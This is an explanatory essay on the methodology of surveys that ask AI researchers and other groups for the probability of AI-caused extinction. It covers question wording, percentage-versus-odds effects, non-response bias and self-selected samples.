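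A comparison with the general question is more suggestive. That question has only two possible answers, that the event happens or that it doesn't, so the equal share is 50%. Its mean was 16.2%, against 9% for the long-run question. One would expect the long-run figure to be higher, since "extremely bad" is the broader description and the long-run question also asks respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything. Partition dependence predicts the order that AI Impacts found, but so does the ambiguity of "disempowerment", if some respondents imagined a comfortable version that they didn't consider extremely bad.

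### Tasks and occupations

The largest wording effect in the survey is in the questions about when machines will outperform human workers, not in those about extinction. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do this at every task, a milestone the long-run question assumes will be reached, and asked others when they would be able to do it in every occupation. Combining the 2023 answers, Grace and colleagues get a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also over sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

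An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Both questions included an instruction to consider what is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines, so slow adoption can't explain the difference. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for it. They say respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. They also note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

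The questions before the occupations question also differed. Respondents first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and date that too. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, which resembles unpacking the alternative. For example, someone who had just given 2150 for judges could hardly give 2047 for all occupations.

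Even for the same event, forecasts changed with the format of the question. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, and the other half estimated the probability for fixed years. The first group put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They write that if unimportant changes to a question greatly change the answers, even the combined answer to any one version is a poor guide. The extinction medians look more stable, at 5% or 10% in every version, but the versions also differ less from one another. Three of the four questions share the same key phrase and differ in a few words, and none made respondents work through specific cases first. Changing the response format from percentages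 to odds can matter far more, as described in the next section.

Wording doesn't always matter. When AI Impacts asked how much priority society should give AI safety research, half the respondents in 2023 saw an extra example about bias in AI models. The two halves gave almost the same answers.

### Asking for the biggest worry

In mid-2024, researchers at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask anyone for a probability of extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Of the 4,260 respondents whose surveys the team analysed, 3,718 wrote a response to this question. The team sorted the responses by hand into about fifty categories, placing some in two or three.

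| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% for existential risk a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative dangers receive. It does show that extinction isn't most AI researchers' main worry. But it doesn't contradict a median of 5%, because naming a main worry is different from estimating a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 95% chance that AI will flood elections with lies may well name the lies as their main worry. If every researcher answered this way, the median probability of catastrophe would be 5%, and nobody would name it as their main worry.

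The AI Impacts respondents show the same pattern when asked about a range of risks. Of the eleven scenarios they rated, the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked lower. The two surveys therefore found similar priorities among researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues are only partly right that AI Impacts' approach leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The extinction questions leave none, but elsewhere in the questionnaire respondents could rate other risks and even add a scenario of their own.

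The 3% also depends on how the coders defined their categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. Together, the categories for existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment make up at most 8.4% of answers. The coders defined disempowerment as a loss of human agency or meaning due to automation, which is much milder than what AI Impacts meant. A researcher who wrote "bad actors" may have been thinking of online fraud or of a virus that kills billions, but the coders put the answer under malicious use either way.

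In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, even though those outcomes are more extreme than the catastrophe the linguists were asked about. The two groups work in different specialities, and the linguists answered before ChatGPT came out, but some of the difference probably comes from the word "plausible", which many people wouldn't use for a one-in-twenty chance.

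### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Sometimes respondents answer one question and the report describes another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, presented the first results from a panel of experts who answer regular rounds of questions about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. The report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The panellists, however, had estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match. (LEAP is the panel's abbreviation.)

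Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning the election.

In an example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. Her average expectation for the share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The organisers scored forecasts by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, not the 23% chance she gives to rapid progress. If they had scored by absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

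The institute corrected the wording and defended the design, with some justification. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes, so the organisers can check who forecast well. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the mistake affected one question in a long report whose main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence.

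The correction can't fix any confusion among the respondents. One of them, a superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), said he had misread the question, and titotal doubts that he was the only one. titotal would have asked for the probability directly and then added a second question that can be scored. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), a later round asked panellists when they expected a "rapid AI progress" scenario, which is closer to what readers want to know.

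AI Impacts avoided this problem by asking respondents directly what probability they put on a catastrophe, but this means nobody will ever be able to score the answers for accuracy.

### Whether the questions presuppose the threat

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He told Scientific American that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some ask respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions.

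He is right that the assumption is controversial. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, without defining the term, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. But the assumption can't have produced the 5%, because the general question doesn't include it and had the same median and a higher mean.

The questions also did not force respondents to express alarm, since they could give the worst outcome a probability of zero. If most had done so, the results would have been reassuring. Grace and colleagues report that 36% gave a probability of zero to the best outcome, the worst outcome or both.

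A subtler objection is that asking about extinction makes it seem worth considering, whatever the response options are. AI Impacts gives two replies in its *FAQ*. Before launching the survey, the team had test respondents explain aloud how they understood the questions and chose their answers. In the survey itself, half the respondents rated risks such as misinformation and inequality before the questionnaire mentioned extinction.

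Talking aloud can reveal that a tester has misunderstood a question, but a tester who understands it can still pick up the suggestion that extinction is a real possibility. The reply about order is better, though the list of risks that came first included engineered viruses and a powerful AI that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong, as well as everyday matters. A random half of respondents saw that list, so comparing the two halves' answers to the extinction questions in the public data would show whether it made a difference.

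## Percentages, odds and very small probabilities

The second premise is that a respondent's number reflects how strongly they believe the event will happen. This premise can fail even when the question is clear. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example in a podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalls it, Khan said she had to be an optimist, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

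Khan's optimistic number is three times the median in the AI Impacts survey. If researchers use percentages as she did, many may have typed 5% to mean "almost certainly not". The most striking evidence that people answer this way comes from a survey of the American public.

### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change one another's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first results. For comparison, the team also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. The graduates answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the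 specialists.

The team went back to the same people with a different form, which first listed ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Fall |
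|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Both medians fell by a factor of almost a million. The team had switched from asking for percentages to asking for odds and had added examples at the same time, but people usually attribute the whole fall to the switch. ("1 in 20" is really a probability, and the matching odds are 1 to 19, but for rare events the two are almost the same.) The respondents were also answering for the second time, and being asked again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Nobody was randomly assigned to one form or the other, so the result cannot show which of the changes caused the fall.

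A later variation suggests that the examples influenced people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the team removed the rarest events from the list and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on it. He thinks these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may only be trying to say that the risk is very low, and so pick the lowest number on any list they get.

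The median could also have fallen without everybody's answer falling. At least half the participants must have given 1 in 15 million or less the second time, but the others could have stayed at 5%, 10% or 50% without affecting the median.

The second set of answers was not obviously better. The public survey also asked in what year humanity will die out, and the median answer was 2500. If the yearly risk never changed, an even chance of extinction by 2500 would imply a chance of about 11% by 2100, while a risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100 would mean it took roughly 800 million years to reach an even chance. People could consistently give both answers if they expected almost all the danger to come after 2100, but it's more likely that many of them had no settled belief for either answer format to reveal.

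### How the response scale shapes the answer

Most everyday percentages, such as a candidate's share of the vote or the chance of rain, are between 1% and 99%. People tend to use "1 in X" for rare events, such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. Someone who thinks AI extinction is extremely unlikely but not impossible may have no number in mind, and will look for one that sounds right in the format they are given. As a percentage, 2% or 5% sounds low, but "1 in 20", which equals 5%, sounds alarming compared with the odds of being struck by lightning.

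Answering in whole percentages also makes very small probabilities harder to report. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 would have to type 0.01%, and people who are guessing rarely type decimals, which look more precise than a guess should be. The long-run question in the AI Impacts survey probably encouraged whole numbers further, because respondents had to make five answers add up to 100%.

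Response scales can influence professionals too. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians whose response scale had more options among the small probabilities judged the same patients less likely to do harm. Neither training in how to make such judgements nor asking for frequencies ("how many out of 100 such patients") instead of probabilities removed the effect. Unlike AI researchers judging extinction, these clinicians were judging the kind of case they see at work. The effect was far smaller than a factor of a million, though.

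The clinicians also reacted differently to the same risk in different formats. 41% refused to discharge a patient when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, compared with 21% when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. Slovic and colleagues suggest that counts of people bring to mind frightening images of attackers. If so, a respondent who wants to sound unworried must give a much smaller probability in the "1 in X" format than in percentages.

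Asking people about a very unlikely event, as a survey question on extinction does, may itself raise their estimates. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation), note that people's judgments of tiny probabilities have long been known to be unstable. People mostly treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but they give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it.

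Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* that some people write 50 as shorthand for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. They did so more often when they could write any number than when they had a marked scale in front of them. A researcher who has never thought about extinction might well do the same. If one in ten respondents to the general question had done so, those answers alone would supply 5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean. Because they are all above the median, removing them would lower it only to what is now the 45th percentile, which is also 5% when AI Impacts combines the three versions of the question. "Fifty-fifty" answers can therefore make researchers look more worried on average than they are, but they can't explain the median of 5%.

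### Why frequencies don't solve the problem

A well-known body of research found that people reason better with frequencies, but it doesn't show that AI researchers should have answered the surveys that way, because it concerns a different task. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave people problems in which they had to combine several known numbers. In the best-known problem, 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Most people give far too high a figure when asked how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer.

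The same facts are easier to use as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as someone might encounter them one at a time. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive, or roughly 8%, have cancer. Across fifteen such problems, people gave correct solutions 16% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. The counts help because they already include how common the disease is, and most of the arithmetic is done.

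No such counts exist for AI extinction, so "1 in 30 million" is another way of writing a very small fraction. A respondent can imagine 30 million possible Earths, but doing so gives them no new information about the risk.

Rare cases can be hard to imagine even when they exist. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get several thousand probabilities about oesophageal cancer from medical specialists. The disease is uncommon in the Netherlands, and the specialists found it difficult, if not impossible, to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics. Marking probabilities on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1 suited them no better. They felt the line gave them too little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat.

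For one-off events, the evidence doesn't clearly favour frequencies over probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites a study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier research. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages would need decimals, but warns against comparing "1 in X" chances with different values of X. Some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger. A survey respondent who made that mistake would enter a larger X to express greater worry.

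Some philosophers and economists have doubted that one-off events can have probabilities. Others, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note, argue that every event is unique in some way, depending on which similar events it is compared with. Mellers and colleagues report that finer response scales are among the things that improve forecasts of unique geopolitical events. Percentages can clearly carry information about such events. But a forecaster of elections or trade deals sees how earlier forecasts turned out, and rarely has to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

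### AI Impacts' reply

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace responds to the suspicion that people who answer "5%" mean something much smaller. She first argues that rounding can't explain the answer, because a respondent who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number will type 0 or 1, and "it's hard to see how you would get to 5%". She suspects that many of the zeros and ones do stand for tiny fractions, but changing them wouldn't change the median.

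That rules out rounding, but some respondents may start from the words "extremely unlikely" and look for a percentage to match, without ever having a figure like 0.0001% in mind to round. Khan answered 15%, though she too could have answered 0% or 1%.

Grace's second answer is better. If 5% means less than 1%, she asks, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? Many researchers gave such high answers, and it would be odd if one large group truly believed the risk was above 10%, another believed it was near zero, and almost nobody believed it was around 5%. Such a split is still possible, particularly on a subject that divides people this sharply. On the long-run question, 20% of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%. If all of them meant "practically zero", the median would drop to what is now the 30th percentile, somewhere below 5%, but the 38% who answered 10% or more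 would be unaffected. One could explain away some of those answers too, by reading 50% as "no idea" and some of the 10% and 15% answers as Khan's kind of optimism, but it is hard to find a similar explanation for 20%, 30% or 40%. The finding that a large minority of researchers are worried is therefore more reliable than the median.

Her third answer is that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the others. If a few examples of rare events were enough to lower people's estimates permanently, these respondents should have come across such examples and given lower numbers. This is weak evidence, because people who worry about a danger think about it more, and they would have started with higher estimates. What they read about AI risk also includes many other people's percentages and little about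 rare events such as lightning strikes, so they may just have had more practice with the percentage scale, whose reliability is in doubt.

Writing in October 2025, Grace called the effect "extreme and surprising" and noted that, as far as she knew, it had been observed only once. Nobody appears to have published a replication since, whether with the public, superforecasters or AI researchers. But the study of clinicians found an effect in the same direction about 25 years ago, so only its size is surprising. Grace is right that even a robust effect would leave open which answers to trust. The public's 1 in 15 million is so hard to reconcile with its own median extinction date that it can hardly be the public's true belief.

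For now, we can only guess how far the effect would carry over to researchers. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of its experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public. A reader agreed but replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still be large. If experts' answers fell by four orders of magnitude instead of six, a 2% risk would become 1 in 500,000.

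AI Impacts' respondents differ a lot from the tournament's experts, since most had not studied the risk and had about sixteen minutes for the whole form. But they work with numbers for a living, and it would be astonishing if their median fell anywhere near a millionfold in another format. It could fall to 1% or less, given that 42% of them already answered below 5% on the long-run question. For now, the 5% median is decent evidence that the typical researcher doesn't treat catastrophe as impossible, but poor evidence that they would reject 1% or 0.5% as too low.

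### An experiment that would settle it

A survey team could test the effects of the answer format and the examples by varying them separately. A reader in the Forecasting Research Institute's comment thread suggested showing some people rare events as percentages, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%. Others would answer as "1 in X" after seeing mostly more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

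The full version needs AI researchers randomly divided into four groups. Each researcher would answer the extinction question only once, so that an earlier answer couldn't influence a later one.

| | No examples | Examples of rare and common events |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer as a percentage** | Group A (the present survey) | Group B |
| **Answer as "1 in X"** | Group C | Group D (closest to the public's second form) |

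If C and D gave much lower answers than A and B, the format would be responsible. If B and D gave much lower answers than A and C, the examples would be responsible. If only D's answers were lower, the effect would require both the format and the examples. If all four groups gave similar answers, the second premise would have passed its hardest test. A fifth group, shown only examples of common events, would show whether people are learning what small probabilities look like or just copying the bottom of the list, as some of the public did.

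AI Impacts has enough respondents for this. The 2,778 people who took part in 2023 would make four groups of almost 700, about as many as answered the 100-year question. It would be most useful to compare the share of each group that puts the risk below 1%. With groups of that size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five or six percentage points.

This would show whether researchers' answers depend on the format, but not which format to believe. To find that out, the same people would also have to estimate how often some rare events with known frequencies occur, using their own group's format. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that these could include deaths from lightning or falling fridges. He said that a project led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov was already testing people on low and middling probabilities. Early results from a few hundred participants showed that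 some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others, though Karger didn't yet know whether that would hold up. The same experiment could also include a method that Forecasting Research Institute and Morris mention, asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A researcher who typed 5% and then answered "lower" would show that they hadn't meant one chance in twenty.

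## Who answers, who declines and who volunteers an estimate

The third premise is that the respondents represent the field. In 2023 the invitation from AI Impacts reached 18,459 researchers, and 15,681 of them didn't answer any questions. If those researchers would have given very different probabilities, the 5% median describes only the kind of researcher who fills in surveys about the future of AI.

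### What a 15% response rate leaves open

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who don't answer differ in opinion from those who do. For a mean, the size of the error is:

bias = share not responding × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

The mean on the general question was 16.2%. Suppose the researchers who didn't reply would have averaged 6.2%. The bias is the share who didn't reply times the difference between the two groups' means, which is 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points. The true mean for the field would then be 7.7%. If the researchers who didn't reply would also have averaged 16.2%, the bias would be zero, however few people replied. At a given response rate, the number of respondents doesn't affect the bias, so a sample of 2,778 doesn't reduce it.

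In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate as normal or better. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. The University College London survey got 4%. This is a fair answer to the charge that the team was sloppy, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

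Without any assumption about the 85% of researchers who did not reply, the field's median could be anything from 0%, if they would all have answered 0%, to 100%, if they would all have answered 100%. The replies narrow the share of researchers who would answer 10% or more to the long-run question only slightly, to between 6% and 91%. Since 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more on that question, 87% of researchers would have had to reply to guarantee that the field's median is at least 5%.

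Refusals bias the survey's results when people's reasons for declining are related to their opinions about extinction. Researchers who didn't answer because they were on holiday don't bias the results, but those who ignored the email because the subject seemed silly or too upsetting can.

### How lopsided the response would have to be

On the long-run question, 38% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. If researchers this worried were twice as likely to reply as the others, each worried respondent would represent half as many people in the field. For every 100 respondents, the ratio of worried to other researchers would then be 19 to 62 instead of 38 to 62, which makes the worried share 23%. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions and gives the response rates that each would require.

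| Worried researchers' chance of replying, compared with the others | True share giving 10% or more | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 55% | 10% | 21% |
| The same | 38% | 15% | 15% |
| Twice | 23% | 24% | 12% |
| Three times | 17% | 34% | 11% |
| 5.5 times | 10% | 57% | 10% |

If only 10% of researchers put the risk at 10% or higher, more than half of that group must have answered an email from strangers that didn't mention risk, while nine in ten of their colleagues ignored it. That is hard to believe. It is easier to believe that worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as their colleagues, in which case almost a quarter of the field would still put the risk at 10% or higher.

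The median is far more sensitive to who replies. About 58 in 100 respondents gave 5% or more and 42 gave less, so if the first group was 1.4 times as likely to reply, the field's true median is below 5%. Response rates of about 17% and 13% would be enough, and a gap that small could easily go unnoticed. A modest difference in who replied may also be one reason the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had a median of only 2%.

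### What the 2023 survey did to limit the bias

Grace and colleagues' invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. They also tested a $50 payment by offering it to one of two random groups of about 1,000 people each. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. Payment is a good remedy for self-selection because it attracts people who don't care about the subject.

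Keeping the emails vague worked less well, because they named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds of the survey. According to Scientific American, some AI researchers distrust AI Impacts because some of its funders support effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on AI's existential risks. A researcher who knew of that connection could guess that the survey would ask about those risks. In 2022 Katja Grace tried different logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its warnings about AI. She reports in the *FAQ* that every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders, but admits that this was not a careful experiment. Even in a careful one, response rates would not show whether the logos changed who answered, since a logo that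 attracts ten worried researchers and puts off ten sceptics leaves the rate unchanged.

People could also leave after seeing the questions. Of the 3,270 who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that if the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned, and another 5% of the least concerned then skipped the second extinction question, the medians would still be 5%. It also argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they disliked such questions, more of those who started would have quit when they reached them. That inference is weaker, because someone ten minutes into a survey that pays $50 at the end has a reason to put up with a question they dislike.

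The 492 who left at once matter more. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many probably left for reasons unrelated to it. But if all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, adding them to the sample would lower the share of people giving 5% or more from 58% to 49%, just enough to push the median below 5%. The share giving 10% or more would fall only from 38% to about 32%.

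### Checks on who took part

Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is evidence against the common suspicion that people already worried about AI flooded the survey. Even if everyone in that group was a campaigner who answered 10% or more on the long-run question, 31% of the remaining respondents would still have given 10% or more, and 53% at least 5%.

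AI Impacts makes a similar point about respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject, whose median was still 5%. People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they feel strongly about it. This is the survey's best evidence on bias, and it refutes the idea that activists produced the 5%.

The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general.

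These gaps are large, but correcting for them would change the results little. Industry and university researchers had the same median. Of respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, almost the same as in the whole sample. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about one in ten researchers in either group. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would raise the estimates slightly.

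Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't reply when strangers email her asking for more work, and that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". She is right about junior people, judging by the citation figures, but their answers barely differed from those of senior researchers. Her claim about people keen to be heard can't be checked in the same way, because there is no record of who they are.

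### What the checks can't detect

Every comparison with non-respondents relied on facts from public profiles. Two professors of the same sex, at the same university and with equally many citations can hold opposite opinions about AI catastrophe, and only one of them may think a survey on the future of AI is worth answering. The comparisons can't reveal this difference because public profiles don't include professors' estimates of the probability of extinction.

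The check on people who had thought little about the subject has a similar gap, because it covers only those who took part. Among researchers who never think about superhuman machines, the mildly curious may reply more often than those who consider the whole subject science fiction. Both groups would tick "very little", but the mildly curious would then be overrepresented in the data. The long-run median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, but this does little to rule out bias, because the same organisation recruited people in much the same way each time and any bias in the method would have recurred.

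At least one prominent researcher, Thomas Dietterich, declined because of his opinions, but at least one critic, Tim van Erven, answered. To find out how common such refusals are, AI Impacts added a link to its 2024 invitations where people could explain why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands of people invited, twelve used it. Two of them declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

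AI Impacts takes this to mean that opinion might explain about 10% of refusals, though it thinks even that unlikely, and it expects the effect to be small. Suppose that 10% of the 2023 non-respondents refused for such reasons, that all of them would have answered below 5% on the long-run question, and that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. The share of the field answering 5% or more would then be 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%. If the proportion were two in twelve instead of 10%, the share would drop to just under half and the median would fall below 5%. Twelve answers are too few to tell which case is closer to the truth. Even if the twelve were a random sample of everyone who declined, the true proportion could be anywhere from 2% to 48%, and they may not have been, since they went out of their way to explain themselves.

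Grace suggests a better test in the *FAQ*, which is to offer a random group much more than $50. An offer of $500, for example, would probably get replies from many people who would normally ignore the email. If this group's answers matched those of the $50 group, there would be less reason to fear that the remaining non-respondents think differently. If estimates fell as the response rate rose, the trend would give a rough idea of what the rest believe.

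The survey also invited only people who had published at six venues, a limit that payment could not remove. Mitchell objects that it left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, where people tend to worry about present harms. The survey also missed company researchers who no longer publish, some of whom build the most capable systems.

For now, no plausible bias in who replied would overturn the conclusion that a sizeable minority of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. Such a bias could, however, mean that the typical researcher's estimate is 2% rather than 5%.

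### Groups chosen for their interest in the danger

Estimates can be much higher in strongly selected samples. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety. In February 2026, ahead of that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey. Selection was strong because these respondents had chosen careers that make most sense if the danger is serious, had been invited by the organisers, and had agreed to publication.

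In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) analysed the answers of 89 audience members who filled in a form both before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards. Most in this audience were not AI researchers. Half worked outside universities, 15% were retired, and ten described their knowledge of the arguments as expert.

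| Group | How people came to be in it | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, general question, 2023 | Recent paper at a leading venue, then replied to an email | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Career in the field, invitation, consent to publish | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | Chose to attend a talk on the book | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

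Selection doesn't explain all of the differences. The summit question covered any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, but it set a deadline that the general question lacks. The Harvard form used the wording of the general question but added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes one of the main ways a catastrophe might be averted. It also offered seven ranges, with 40–60% in the middle, instead of a blank space, and people who are unsure tend to choose options near the middle of a list. The 2026 groups had also seen over two more years of AI progress.

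The Harvard event shows that a high response rate does not make a sample representative. Of about 180 people in the room, 129 (72%) completed the first form, nearly five times the response rate of the AI Impacts survey. But the audience's views can't be taken as those of Boston, let alone of AI researchers, because the people in the room were already a selected group.

The higher numbers could still be right despite the strong selection. People at the summit have probably spent more time on the arguments than most people who publish machine learning papers. But the selection favors people who were alarmed by the subject as well as people who know it, and we can't tell from their answers alone how much knowledge and alarm each contribute to the 25%.

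### The estimates of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says the thread was viewed more than 170 million times within days.

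Colleagues then added their own estimates. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". This is much more alarming than a 10% answer in the survey, because it excludes disempowerment and covers only ten years. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in a video. It was one of a series that the nonprofit Palisade Research had collected from current and former laboratory staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

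These statements are a worse sample of researchers' views than any of the surveys, because nobody knows how many people could have spoken and didn't. In a hypothetical group of 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, if 2% put the risk above 10% and one in ten of those 100 people posts about it, the public sees ten warnings. The public also sees ten if 60% hold that view and one in 300 of them posts. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists nine people who spoke up, and such a list could look the same in both cases. Its editors chose people because they had warned of the danger, so a colleague who thought Coxon was exaggerating could not have been included.

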